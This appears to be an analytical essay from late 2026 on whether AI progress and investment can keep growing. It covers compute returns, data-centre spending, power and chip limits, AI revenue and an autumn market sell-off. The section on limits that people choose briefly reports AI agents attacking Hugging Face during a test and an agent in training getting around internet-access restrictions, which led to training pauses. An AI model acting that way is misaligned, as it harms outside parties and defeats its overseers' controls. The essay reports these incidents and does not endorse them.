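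The return per doubling of compute also seems to have risen in 2024. Before April 2024, the index gained about 8 points a year while compute was already growing four- to fivefold annually, or roughly 3.5 to 4 points per doubling. Reasoning models probably made each unit of compute more useful, but they also led developers to use more compute for reinforcement learning and for running models. An estimate based on training compute may miss much of that increase, which could explain some of the apparent rise in returns.

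The same uncertainty is worse for 2026, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the recent pace of 19 points a year would mean about 8 points per doubling of compute, and returns would have improved again. If it grew ninefold, the return would still be 6 points, and the faster progress would come entirely from faster growth in compute. The 2026 record is therefore good evidence that progress continued, but very weak evidence about how much compute it took.

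### Predictions that were wrong in the other direction

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. These experts were asked for considered estimates and were not known sceptics, so underestimating progress seems to be fairly widespread. The tendency may apply mainly to benchmarks, where results have improved fastest.

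The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the speed of AI progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. When the group later compared the scenario with events, it found that progress had been slower. Progress can be faster than a cautious panel of experts expects and still be slower than in one of the most aggressive published scenarios.

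The failed predictions of a slowdown are a poor guide to the next few years. There are only a handful, and people remember them partly because they were famous. In any field, if inputs must eventually level off, every forecast of when this will happen looks wrong until it does. Carey, Lohn and Musser were too pessimistic about what would follow the trend they criticised, but their arithmetic applies to any exponential, including a fivefold one, which just takes longer to reach the limit.

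## How long can spending and compute keep growing?

Today's spending on AI can't keep growing exponentially either. Most of it comes from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) was about $410 billion in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. After reporting their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025.

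By late October, the figure in the news had risen to $828 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, got this total by summing the top of each company's range, including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The original four companies' combined guidance had barely changed, at $720 billion to $740 billion in October compared with $720 billion to $745 billion in July (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Most of the apparent jump therefore comes from counting a fifth company, so 77% is a better guide to the growth rate.

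### When would the spending outgrow the economy?

The four companies' spending is equivalent to about 2.2% of American output. This uses output of about $33 trillion for 2026, a rough figure based on data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. BEA (2026) reported a current-account deficit of $190.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025, equal to 2.4% of output, which implies about $32 trillion a year at that point. The projection below assumes that output grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, slightly less than the 5.6% annual rate in The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter*. If spending grows 77% a year, its share of output after n years is:

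**share = 2.2% × (1.77 / 1.05)^n**

The table shows when spending would pass three shares of output at this rate and at two slower ones.

| Yearly growth in spending | Passes 5% of output | Passes 10% | Passes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2031 | 2037 |
| 25% | 2031 | 2035 | 2048 |

If spending kept growing at its 2026 rate, four companies would spend the equivalent of 10% of American output in 2029. A year later they would spend about as much as all private investment in the country today, including housing, which is roughly 18% of output. If the growth rate fell by two-thirds, they would reach 10% only six years later.

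Comparing the spending with American output shows its scale but doesn't set a firm limit. The companies also build in other countries, and many of their chips are imports, which don't count towards American output. Growth could also end much sooner, since three of the four companies already spend more cash than they generate.

### Compute can grow faster or slower than spending

Spending and compute grow at different rates. The four companies' spending grew about 1.8-fold in 2026, while earlier estimates had the supply of AI chips growing 3.3-fold a year and the compute used to train frontier models growing fivefold a year. Better chips explain part of the gap between spending and chip supply, because each dollar buys more computing every year.

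Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of AI compute indefinitely, even if supply growth never slows. If training compute grows fivefold a year while supply grows 3.3-fold, the largest training run must either use a share of the world's AI compute that grows about 1.5-fold a year or run for longer. At that rate, if the largest run uses 5% of the supply today, the largest run in about seven years would need all of it.

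If spending levelled off, compute would keep growing because new chips would add to those already installed, but its growth rate would fall sharply. Suppose companies spend 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, and 4 in every year after that. If prices stay constant and no chips wear out, the installed stock grows 133% in the third year, 57% in the fourth and 36% in the fifth.

### Electricity and grid connections

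Physical shortages might end the growth before a lack of money does. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, allowing about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Chip production allowed about 50,000 times and training data about 80,000 times. The delay in moving data between chips was the loosest, allowing about a million times. The estimates were very uncertain, but they suggested that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade.

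Epoch AI thought a single data-centre campus might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, but some construction on that scale is happening much sooner. The Bulgarian news report *"Спейсекс" може да задмине "Гугъл" по мощности за AI за 18 месеца*, from БНТ, says SpaceX expects its Colossus 2 site to grow from 0.4 gigawatts in January 2026 to 2.4 by the end of the year.

Before a large data centre can connect to the grid, the utility has to check whether its lines and transformers can carry the load, and often has to build new ones, which can take years. SpaceX avoided much of this delay by installing its own gas turbines. According to TechRadar's *SpaceX säger sig kunna bygga mer datorkapacitet än Google*, Colossus 2 has 89 turbines that can generate about 2.5 gigawatts, but environmental limits will eventually restrict them to about 1.24 gigawatts. The grid should supply another 1.2 gigawatts, and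 analysts think the site will still be about 0.3 gigawatts short. Batteries could cover some of that shortfall when demand fluctuates.

Other companies can copy this approach only if they can get turbines, which are also scarce, and permission to run them. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, named power, permits and skilled labour as limits on new capacity.

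JPMorgan analysts expect the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. Running constantly, these would use about a third as much electricity as the United States does now, though not all of them would be in the United States. JPMorgan puts the cost at $7 trillion, or about $46 billion a gigawatt. At the $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt that Zitron assumes, the same capacity would cost $12 trillion to $15 trillion, so the money might run out well before the industry builds it all.

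### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs an advanced processor, fast memory, and specialised packaging to join them. A shortage of any one limits how many chips can be made, and a new factory takes years to build. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the likely bottlenecks, and memory has since become a serious one.

The research firm Gartner calls the resulting price rises "memflation". It said in April that buyers were unlikely to get much relief before late 2027, and its analyst John-David Lovelock later said the problem could last into 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*. Existing chips have also become more expensive to rent. Thoelcke reports that CoreWeave's rental prices for two older generations of AI chips rose 30% to 50% in a single quarter.

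Rising prices make spending a worse guide to compute. Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports Gartner's forecast that spending on AI servers will rise 81% in 2027, from $528 billion to $957 billion, partly because of higher prices. If the price of a comparable server rose 20%, 81% more money would buy only about 51% more servers. A company could report record spending while its compute grew more slowly than before.

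It isn't clear whether chips or electricity are now the tighter limit. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) reported in August that chip and memory supply were emerging as the physical limits on SpaceX's construction. By October, БНТ reports, Musk was saying that power generation and cooling held the company back more than chips did. Both could have been true at the time, because a company that secures more chips soon needs more power and cooling to run them.

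### Construction time

Data centres take several years to plan and build, so today's spending depends partly on decisions made years ago. JPMorgan's analysts write that much of the 2027 construction is already funded, and that money raised in 2027 is "really for 2028". Meta has agreed to lease two large data centres, but Fitzgerald notes that the leases don't begin until 2028 and 2029.

Delays can reduce spending even when a company wants to spend more. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* reports a warning from the investor Chamath Palihapitiya that construction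 delays and financing problems could also leave computing capacity idle in 2027. Elon Musk largely agreed, but thought SpaceX was in a better position than most.

Long lead times also make it hard to cut spending quickly. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Meta had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, according to Portfolio.hu's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. These totals cover several years and include more than construction, and companies may be able to renegotiate or cancel some of the contracts. Even so, a sharp fall in spending in 2027 looks unlikely unless those agreements break down.

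### Training data

Developers have already used much of the good text that people have published. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Under DeepMind's 2022 training recipe, text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, text must grow about 2.2-fold. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate of growth, the amount would pass 300 trillion in 2028, within Epoch AI's range.

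Companies can keep buying chips when text runs short, but the chips become less useful for pre-training. Developers can respond by reusing text, adding images and video, or having models generate new training material. They can also put more compute into reinforcement learning, which doesn't need more web pages. Ord suggests that companies might divide compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in a ratio of about 3:1:2. He expects pre-training's share to fall as high-quality text runs out (Tremlett and Ord).

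A shortage of training text is the physical limit closest to a decreasing return, because it reduces how much improvement a company gets from each unit of compute, whereas a shortage of electrical transformers reduces how much compute the company can use. But if other training methods work well enough, running out of text may mainly change what developers use their compute for.

### When do forecasters expect the turn?

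Most forecasters expect spending to keep growing in 2027 but to grow much more slowly, or not at all, in 2028. *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) reports one of the earlier forecasts, from the bank UBS in July. Later ones come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) and the Bloomberg report. A Chinese news report, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), adds two forecasts for 2028. In the table, "hyperscalers" are the largest cloud companies and, usually, Meta.

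| Forecaster | Spending covered | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Hyperscalers | 25% | 6% |
| Entext | Hyperscalers | about 25% | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | 50% | – |
| Analysts' consensus, S&P Global | Technology infrastructure | 52% | – |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | over 57% | – |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related | nearly 100% | about 0% |
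| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | – | 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | about −10% |

The forecasts for 2027 differ partly because they cover different companies. UBS's forecast now looks too low. UBS expected hyperscalers to spend $673 billion in 2026, but four companies alone now plan to spend at least $720 billion. Its figures for the following years imply about $840 billion in 2027 and $890 billion in 2028, while several banks expect $1 trillion or more in 2027.

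The forecasts for 2028 are closer together, ranging from a 10% fall to a 12% rise. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies have said little about 2028 and analysts may assume that very fast growth fades beyond the period covered by company guidance. Analysts could also be right about 2028 without expecting the boom to end. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* reports a consensus forecast that hyperscalers' spending will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion by 2030, an average of about 19% a year.

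A more pessimistic investor, Stephanie Link of Hightower, suggested in November that data-centre spending by 2030 might total $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion she had expected. If four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, that leaves $2 trillion to $3 trillion for the next three years. Yearly spending would then have to average no more than its 2027 level, even if no other company built anything.

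Ord also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", but he is referring to AI progress rather than spending. Progress could slow as he predicts while spending rises as fast as ever. UBS could also be right about spending even if each new chip were as useful as the last.

### What the companies say about 2027

None of the large American companies has announced a spending cut for 2027. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, plans to spend "meaningfully more" than the $220 billion expected in 2026, and believes the company's cloud business can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis, says Alphabet has signalled more than $300 billion, up from about $200 billion, though the company's published guidance does not include that number. The same article reports that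 Nebius, a smaller cloud company, plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion, up from about $27 billion in 2026.

SpaceX has the most ambitious plan. Musk wants to add 10 gigawatts in 2027 and finish the year with about 13. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that this would cost at least $225 billion. *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* (Finance.ua), citing the *Financial Times*, reports planned spending of $278 billion. Either figure would be more than double SpaceX's spending in 2026. Analysts have found about 9 gigawatts of potential capacity at its sites, so the target may be physically possible, but finished buildings still need power, cooling and servers.

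The main signs of caution come from China. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028.

Promises to spend more are compatible with most forecasts of a slowdown. If Amazon increased its spending from $220 billion to $275 billion, it would be spending meaningfully more, but its 25% growth would be only a third of the rate for the four companies in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. On that estimate, spending growth could begin to slow in 2027 even if every company keeps its promise.

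### Limits that people choose

Spending and compute can also stop growing because companies or governments choose to limit them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused other training that let its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning.

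Such pauses slow progress only by reducing the compute a company uses, so they are not evidence of decreasing returns. They did not prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Longer or repeated pauses could slow progress more, and they would be easy to mistake for a technical stall if companies did not disclose them.

Governments can restrict construction directly. In July, New York became the first US state to halt large new data centres when it imposed a one-year moratorium. Masoni cites an estimate by the firm Empirical Research that about 70% of American projects face some local resistance. That figure includes mild objections, so it greatly overstates how many projects will fail. Developers can often build in another state, so moratoriums slow total growth much more if many states adopt them at the same time.

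Physical and political limits aren't always easy to tell apart. Colossus 2 has enough turbines to generate about twice as much power as environmental rules allow, so part of its power shortage results from a choice to protect people who live nearby. Texas's pause on data-centre connections is harder to classify, because it may be a response to a real shortage of power.

The November 2026 midterm elections could also lead to tighter federal rules, although Congress would need the president's agreement or enough votes to override his veto. Rules requiring safety tests before release would delay products more than construction, while limits on electricity use or data-centre permits would reduce compute directly. Either kind of rule could end the boom early for investors who had counted on faster growth.

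## Can AI revenue pay for the investment?

Whether companies keep building data centres after 2027 will depend largely on how much the existing ones earn. The owners need enough revenue to pay running costs, recover the purchase price before the equipment loses its value, and make a return. AI revenue is growing very quickly, but so is the amount it has to cover.

### What one year's spending has to earn

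An investor can work out the required revenue with the formula that banks use for mortgage repayments:

**amount needed each year = cost × i / (1 − (1 + i)^(−n))**

Here, i is the yearly return the investor wants, and n is the number of years the asset stays useful. At a return of 10%, $100 of chips must earn about $23 a year after running costs if they last six years, or about $40 a year if they last three. Revenue has to be higher than this to cover the running costs.

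The table applies the formula to the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. It assumes that all the money goes to AI, with 60% spent on chips and servers and 40% on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years. It also assumes that investors want a 10% annual return and that running costs take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue. All these figures except the $725 billion are round numbers for illustration.

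| | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed each year for $435 billion of chips and servers | $100 billion | $175 billion |
| Needed each year for $290 billion of buildings and power equipment | $34 billion | $34 billion |
| Yearly revenue needed, including running costs | $223 billion | $348 billion |

If chips last three years instead of six, the required revenue rises by more than half. Raising the required return from 10% to 18% increases the revenue needed with six-year chips by only a third, to $298 billion.

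Nobody knows how long today's chips will stay useful. A chip may still work after six years but not be worth the electricity it uses, because newer chips do far more with the same power. Rapid progress in chips therefore hurts the owners of old ones. The recent rise in CoreWeave's rental prices suggests that older chips hold their value well, but prices rose during a shortage. The chips could lose value quickly if companies built more data centres than they could fill.

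These totals cover only one year's purchases. If the four companies spent the same amount every year and chips lasted six years, the required revenue would reach about $1.3 trillion by the sixth year. *Les banques tentent désormais de se débarrasser de la dette*, a French article on AI lending, compares $7 trillion of infrastructure spending by 2030 with revenue of at most $3.6 trillion. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because a data centre that opens in 2029 would earn most of its revenue after 2030.

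### What AI earns today

Alphabet publishes enough figures for a rough test. It expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026. Under the same assumptions, that requires $62 billion of revenue a year if chips last six years and $96 billion if they last three. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record* reports that Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose 103% in a year, from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion, which is equivalent to an extra $62 billion a year.

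One year of growth at Google Cloud would therefore just cover one year of Alphabet's spending, if chips last six years. The result is better than it looks, because many of the data centres Alphabet paid for in 2026 have not opened yet. But some of the growth came from services that don't use AI. Alphabet also plans to spend significantly more in 2027, so its cloud revenue would have to grow by more than $62 billion to keep up.

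Google Cloud also has a backlog of $561 billion in orders, or more than four years of revenue at the current rate. Backlogs show that demand exceeds supply, but the orders become revenue only if the customers can pay for them. OpenAI, for example, has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times OpenAI's current annual revenue.

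In September, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $70 billion. On 8 October, the *Financial Times* reported that it was close to $50 billion. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) explains that the figures differ because they count sales through partners differently, not because sales fell.

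Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense, while OpenAI records only $80 on some of these sales. Both methods are legal and leave the AI company with the same money. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. It is not fully clear what the higher figure includes, because Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that a source told CNBC it counted partnerships with companies such as Nvidia.

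The choice of method affects how expensive OpenAI's shares look. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, investors would have paid 20 times the higher revenue figure but 28 times the lower one. The method also affects the comparison with Anthropic, whose annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July. Sources expected it to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*. Anthropic's $65 billion is a gross figure, so comparing it with OpenAI's $50 billion overstates Anthropic's lead.

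Anthropic's growth is still the best evidence that AI can earn a lot of money quickly. Its revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its profits are much harder to judge. It reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit that quarter, but the figure excluded share-based pay, and Anthropic signed most of its largest computing deals afterwards. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) puts its 2025 loss at $42 billion, though some of that may have been accounting charges rather than cash.

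### Hanson's argument about pipes

Hanson also proposed revenue as the test in his 2016 essay *This AI boom will also bust*. He asked readers to imagine an invention that made every kind of pipe cheaper. Its benefits could be comparable to the world's total spending on pipes. An invention that helped only the largest pipes would allow impressive demonstrations but be worth much less, because most of the value of pipes is in small ones.

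Hanson thought deep learning was profitable only on the biggest problems, because it needed a lot of data and skilled staff. Companies mostly used data to make simple predictions from small datasets, and older statistical methods handled these well. He thought managers were using deep learning on small problems because it was fashionable, probably at a net loss.

Hanson then considered a well-known estimate that computers might take over 47% of American jobs within a decade or two. He reasoned that such powerful technology would earn a comparable share of the world's income. If the boom were the start of such a change, companies should already have been finding large new sources of revenue in many areas. But he was hearing that most attempts to use deep learning produced less value than the old methods. He concluded that, to the extent the boom rested on such hopes, it "must soon bust".

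The bust Hanson predicted hasn't come, and investment is now far larger than it was in 2016. He may well have been right about the methods of the time. In *This AI boom will also bust*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one person with some experience of neural networks agreed that good data mattered more than the new technique. Another asked whether the boom would bust, or whether more general systems needing less data and supervision would replace the methods Hanson was criticising.

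The second commenter's alternative is closer to what happened. A developer trains one language model and everyone else can use it by typing a request, so a company no longer needs its own dataset and specialists for each problem. Contrary to Hanson's analogy, this makes AI worth using on small jobs as well as large ones.

His revenue test has held up better than his prediction. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to about $50 billion in September 2026, which is certainly a large new source of revenue. But adding Anthropic's $65 billion brings the total to only about 0.4% of American output. Growth has also been strongest in a few areas, especially coding. These figures are consistent with the early stages of an economic transformation, or with a successful software industry that stops growing long before it transforms the economy.

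Three years later, Hanson still thought that the boom resembled earlier ones and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He noted that people in every boom had pointed to impressive demonstrations. Paying customers are much stronger evidence than demonstrations, so his comparison with earlier booms has become less convincing since 2019.

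### Useful AI without much profit

Even if customers pay a lot for AI, the companies that build it may not keep the money. In *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, economics writer Noah Smith (2025) distinguishes three ways the boom could end badly, each named after an industry.

In Smith's virtual reality scenario, AI is not useful enough to justify the spending. He thinks this is unlikely, because most people who try AI keep using it and developers have barely begun to build applications for existing models. AI could therefore create much more value even if the models stopped improving.

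In the railroad scenario, AI is as useful as its supporters hope, but the revenue arrives after the debts fall due. Smith considers this at least fairly likely. Some of the companies that borrowed the most would go bankrupt, though AI could keep advancing.

He thinks the airline scenario gets too little attention. In it, AI works and creates value quickly but becomes a standard product with low profit margins. Airlines are extremely useful but often make little money, because passengers can easily choose a cheaper one. If several companies sell similar AI models, each has to cut its prices to keep its customers, who then receive most of the benefit.

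The rapid fall in the cost of AI may make revenue hard to sustain. If prices fall as fast as Epoch AI thinks costs do, a company has to sell at least five times as much of the same service each year to keep its revenue constant. It can avoid this by offering something better that rivals can't match yet, but then it has to keep paying for research.

There are already some signs of this competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some models, and Anthropic has warned investors that cheaper open-weight models could put pressure on its prices. Yet Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly while cheaper models were available, so clearly many customers are willing to pay more for better ones. The airline scenario seems most likely for routine work, where a cheap model soon becomes good enough.

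Decreasing returns would make the airline scenario more likely, because they help rivals catch up, but it could happen without them. AI could improve faster than ever while competition kept profits low, and investors would still lose money.

### The sell-off of October to December 2026

Investors began to doubt the payoff in the autumn of 2026. The *Financial Times* published its report on OpenAI's revenue on 8 October. On 16 October, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit on AI debt.

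Banks limit how much they lend to any one industry, so they can run out of room even if they expect the loans to be repaid. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its limit, according to Swissinfo's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*. Selling a loan to make room for another could take five months. Lenders also worried that some of the contracts behind the loans allowed the customer to cancel if a data centre was 180 days late, which would leave the lender with a building that had no tenant.

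Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall on record, erasing about $500 billion of market value. The day before, Alphabet had reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter. It was the second negative quarter in a row. According to The Indian Express' *Google parent Alphabet’s shares plunge over 12%, wiping off $500 billion*, Alphabet had never had negative free cash flow as a public company before 2026.

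Smith had argued that a company is fairly safe if its profits exceed what it spends on data centres, because it could survive losing all of that money. Alphabet no longer passed this test, since its profit was $26.2 billion and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion. But investors had other reasons to sell: growth in search advertising had slowed from 17% to 12%, and they feared that people would use chatbots instead of Google.

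Shares in about four in five companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Microsoft's shares barely moved, although it was also spending heavily on AI. It still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow, according to The Tribune's *Alphabet shares suffer worst-ever single-day fall*. Investors seem to have objected less to AI spending in general than to spending that a company couldn't cover from its own income.

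The pressure spread in November, when Democrats won the midterm elections, raising the prospect of tougher rules for data centres, and Nvidia went through a leadership crisis. On 13 November, the Federal Reserve reported that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in financing AI. This total includes loans to utilities and large technology firms, so only part of it would be at risk if AI projects failed (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026).

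Anthropic went public during this sell-off and raised a record $93.5 billion, including money from extra shares that the banks bought afterwards. Investors had asked for seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains*, but the price soon fell.

| Date | Anthropic share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
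|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | 34% above |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% above |
| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 | 5% above |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 | slightly below |
| 3 December | about $120 | 45% above |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that SpaceX and Facebook also fell below their offer prices soon after listing, and that such early falls do little to predict how a company will do later. Anthropic's recovery within two weeks supports that view. Its long-term prospects can hardly have changed as much as its share price did, so the price is a poor measure of what AI will earn.

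CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them. On 25 November, the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18%. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn if the company paid everything it owed, so 18% means investors saw a serious risk of default. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* also reports record prices for insurance against default by CoreWeave, Oracle, SpaceX and Alphabet.

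The largest companies could still borrow easily, though at somewhat higher rates. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* cites Goldman Sachs's count that hyperscalers issued $296 billion in bonds in 2026, more than the $250 billion the bank had forecast for the whole year. Goldman also raised its forecast for 2027 to $440 billion. But sales of bonds backed by American data centres were 19.9% lower over three months than a year earlier. Companies that depended on AI revenue to repay their debts were finding it harder to borrow, while those with other profitable businesses could keep building.

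Lenders also had political reasons for caution. In late November, banks paused billions of dollars in loans for data centres, mostly in South-east Asia, that serve Chinese companies, after the United States restricted access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* attributes the pause to legal risk, so these loans would have stopped even if AI were very profitable.

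AI shares had begun to recover by early December, but then the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. On 4 December, shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10%. The memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix lost more than 6%. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* adds that OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

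### Why did OpenAI's revenue stop growing?

The *Journal*'s article, which Hindustan Times republished, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. This was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. The comparison used OpenAI's usual accounting method throughout, so the earlier confusion over $70 billion does not explain the lack of growth.

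People familiar with the matter blamed the shortfall largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. That can explain only part of it, because OpenAI released the model on 17 November, more than halfway through the two flat months. Some customers may have delayed spending because they expected a new model, but there is no direct evidence of this.

A billing mistake may also have reduced revenue. Gupta writes in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI accidentally charged most users too little for GPT-6.2 at first. After the correction, subscribers would reach their usage limits 40% faster on GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster on the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which could lead some of them to buy more. OpenAI has not disclosed how much the mistake cost.

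A model that disappoints customers isn't necessarily evidence that AI has reached a limit. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kan and colleagues found it bad at software engineering, which is one of the most valuable uses of AI and one where Anthropic already had a strong position. Customers may have preferred a competitor's model. Anthropic has not published revenue for October and November, so nobody outside the two companies can yet tell whether OpenAI lost sales to Anthropic or demand slowed for both.

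If OpenAI did lose sales to Anthropic, the shortfall would be evidence of the kind of competition Smith describes, but almost no evidence about the returns to research. Investors would have more reason to worry if demand slowed for both companies even though their models were improving. Improvements would then bring in less additional revenue, which could end the boom even if the returns to research stayed the same.

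One bad quarter is weak evidence. In April, The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reported that OpenAI had also missed its revenue target for the first quarter of 2026, but its growth accelerated in the third quarter. OpenAI's optimistic figures need similar caution. The company has said that ChatGPT advertising reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, explained that this was based on a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

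More worrying for investors, OpenAI's revenue seems to follow its model releases closely. Sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September, then stalled when the next model was less popular. If customers increase their spending only when a new model impresses them, even a short slowdown in capability gains could hurt revenue within months. OpenAI has more than $130 billion to help it through such a period. If it had no revenue and its computing commitments were spread evenly, they would use up that money in about eight months.

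## Could AI systems that do AI research offset decreasing returns?

AI companies would depend much less on growing budgets if AI systems could do more of the research themselves. Better AI would add research effort, which would produce still better AI, and progress might stay fast even after the companies stopped hiring people and buying chips. Engineers have long used a similar feedback loop, using computers to design better computer chips. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI may take over far more of the work. A company can also use an improved model for research almost immediately, while a better chip design usually takes years to reach a data centre.

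### When does the feedback sustain itself?

Suppose again that efficiency is growing threefold a year, that β is 1, and that a company then freezes its staff and its stock of chips. This time AI does all the research. Research effort is proportional to efficiency, because halving the compute a model needs lets the company run twice as many copies of it. No company has reached this point, so the numbers are only an illustration. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(r − 1), which gives:

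**length of each doubling = 2^(1 − r) × length of the doubling before**

| | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gain in efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen inputs, no help from AI | 2 times | 6.5-fold |
| AI does the research, r = 0.7 | 1.23 times | 26-fold |
| AI does the research, r = 1 | the same | 243-fold |
| AI does the research, r = 1.3 | 0.81 times | no finite answer |

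The pace of progress holds steady or accelerates only if r is at least 1. Below that, progress still slows, but much more gently than it would without AI's help. With an r of 0.7, the gain over five years is still four times what frozen inputs alone would give. AI systems that do research could therefore prolong the boom even if progress never becomes self-sustaining, as long as it stays fast enough for revenue to catch up with spending.

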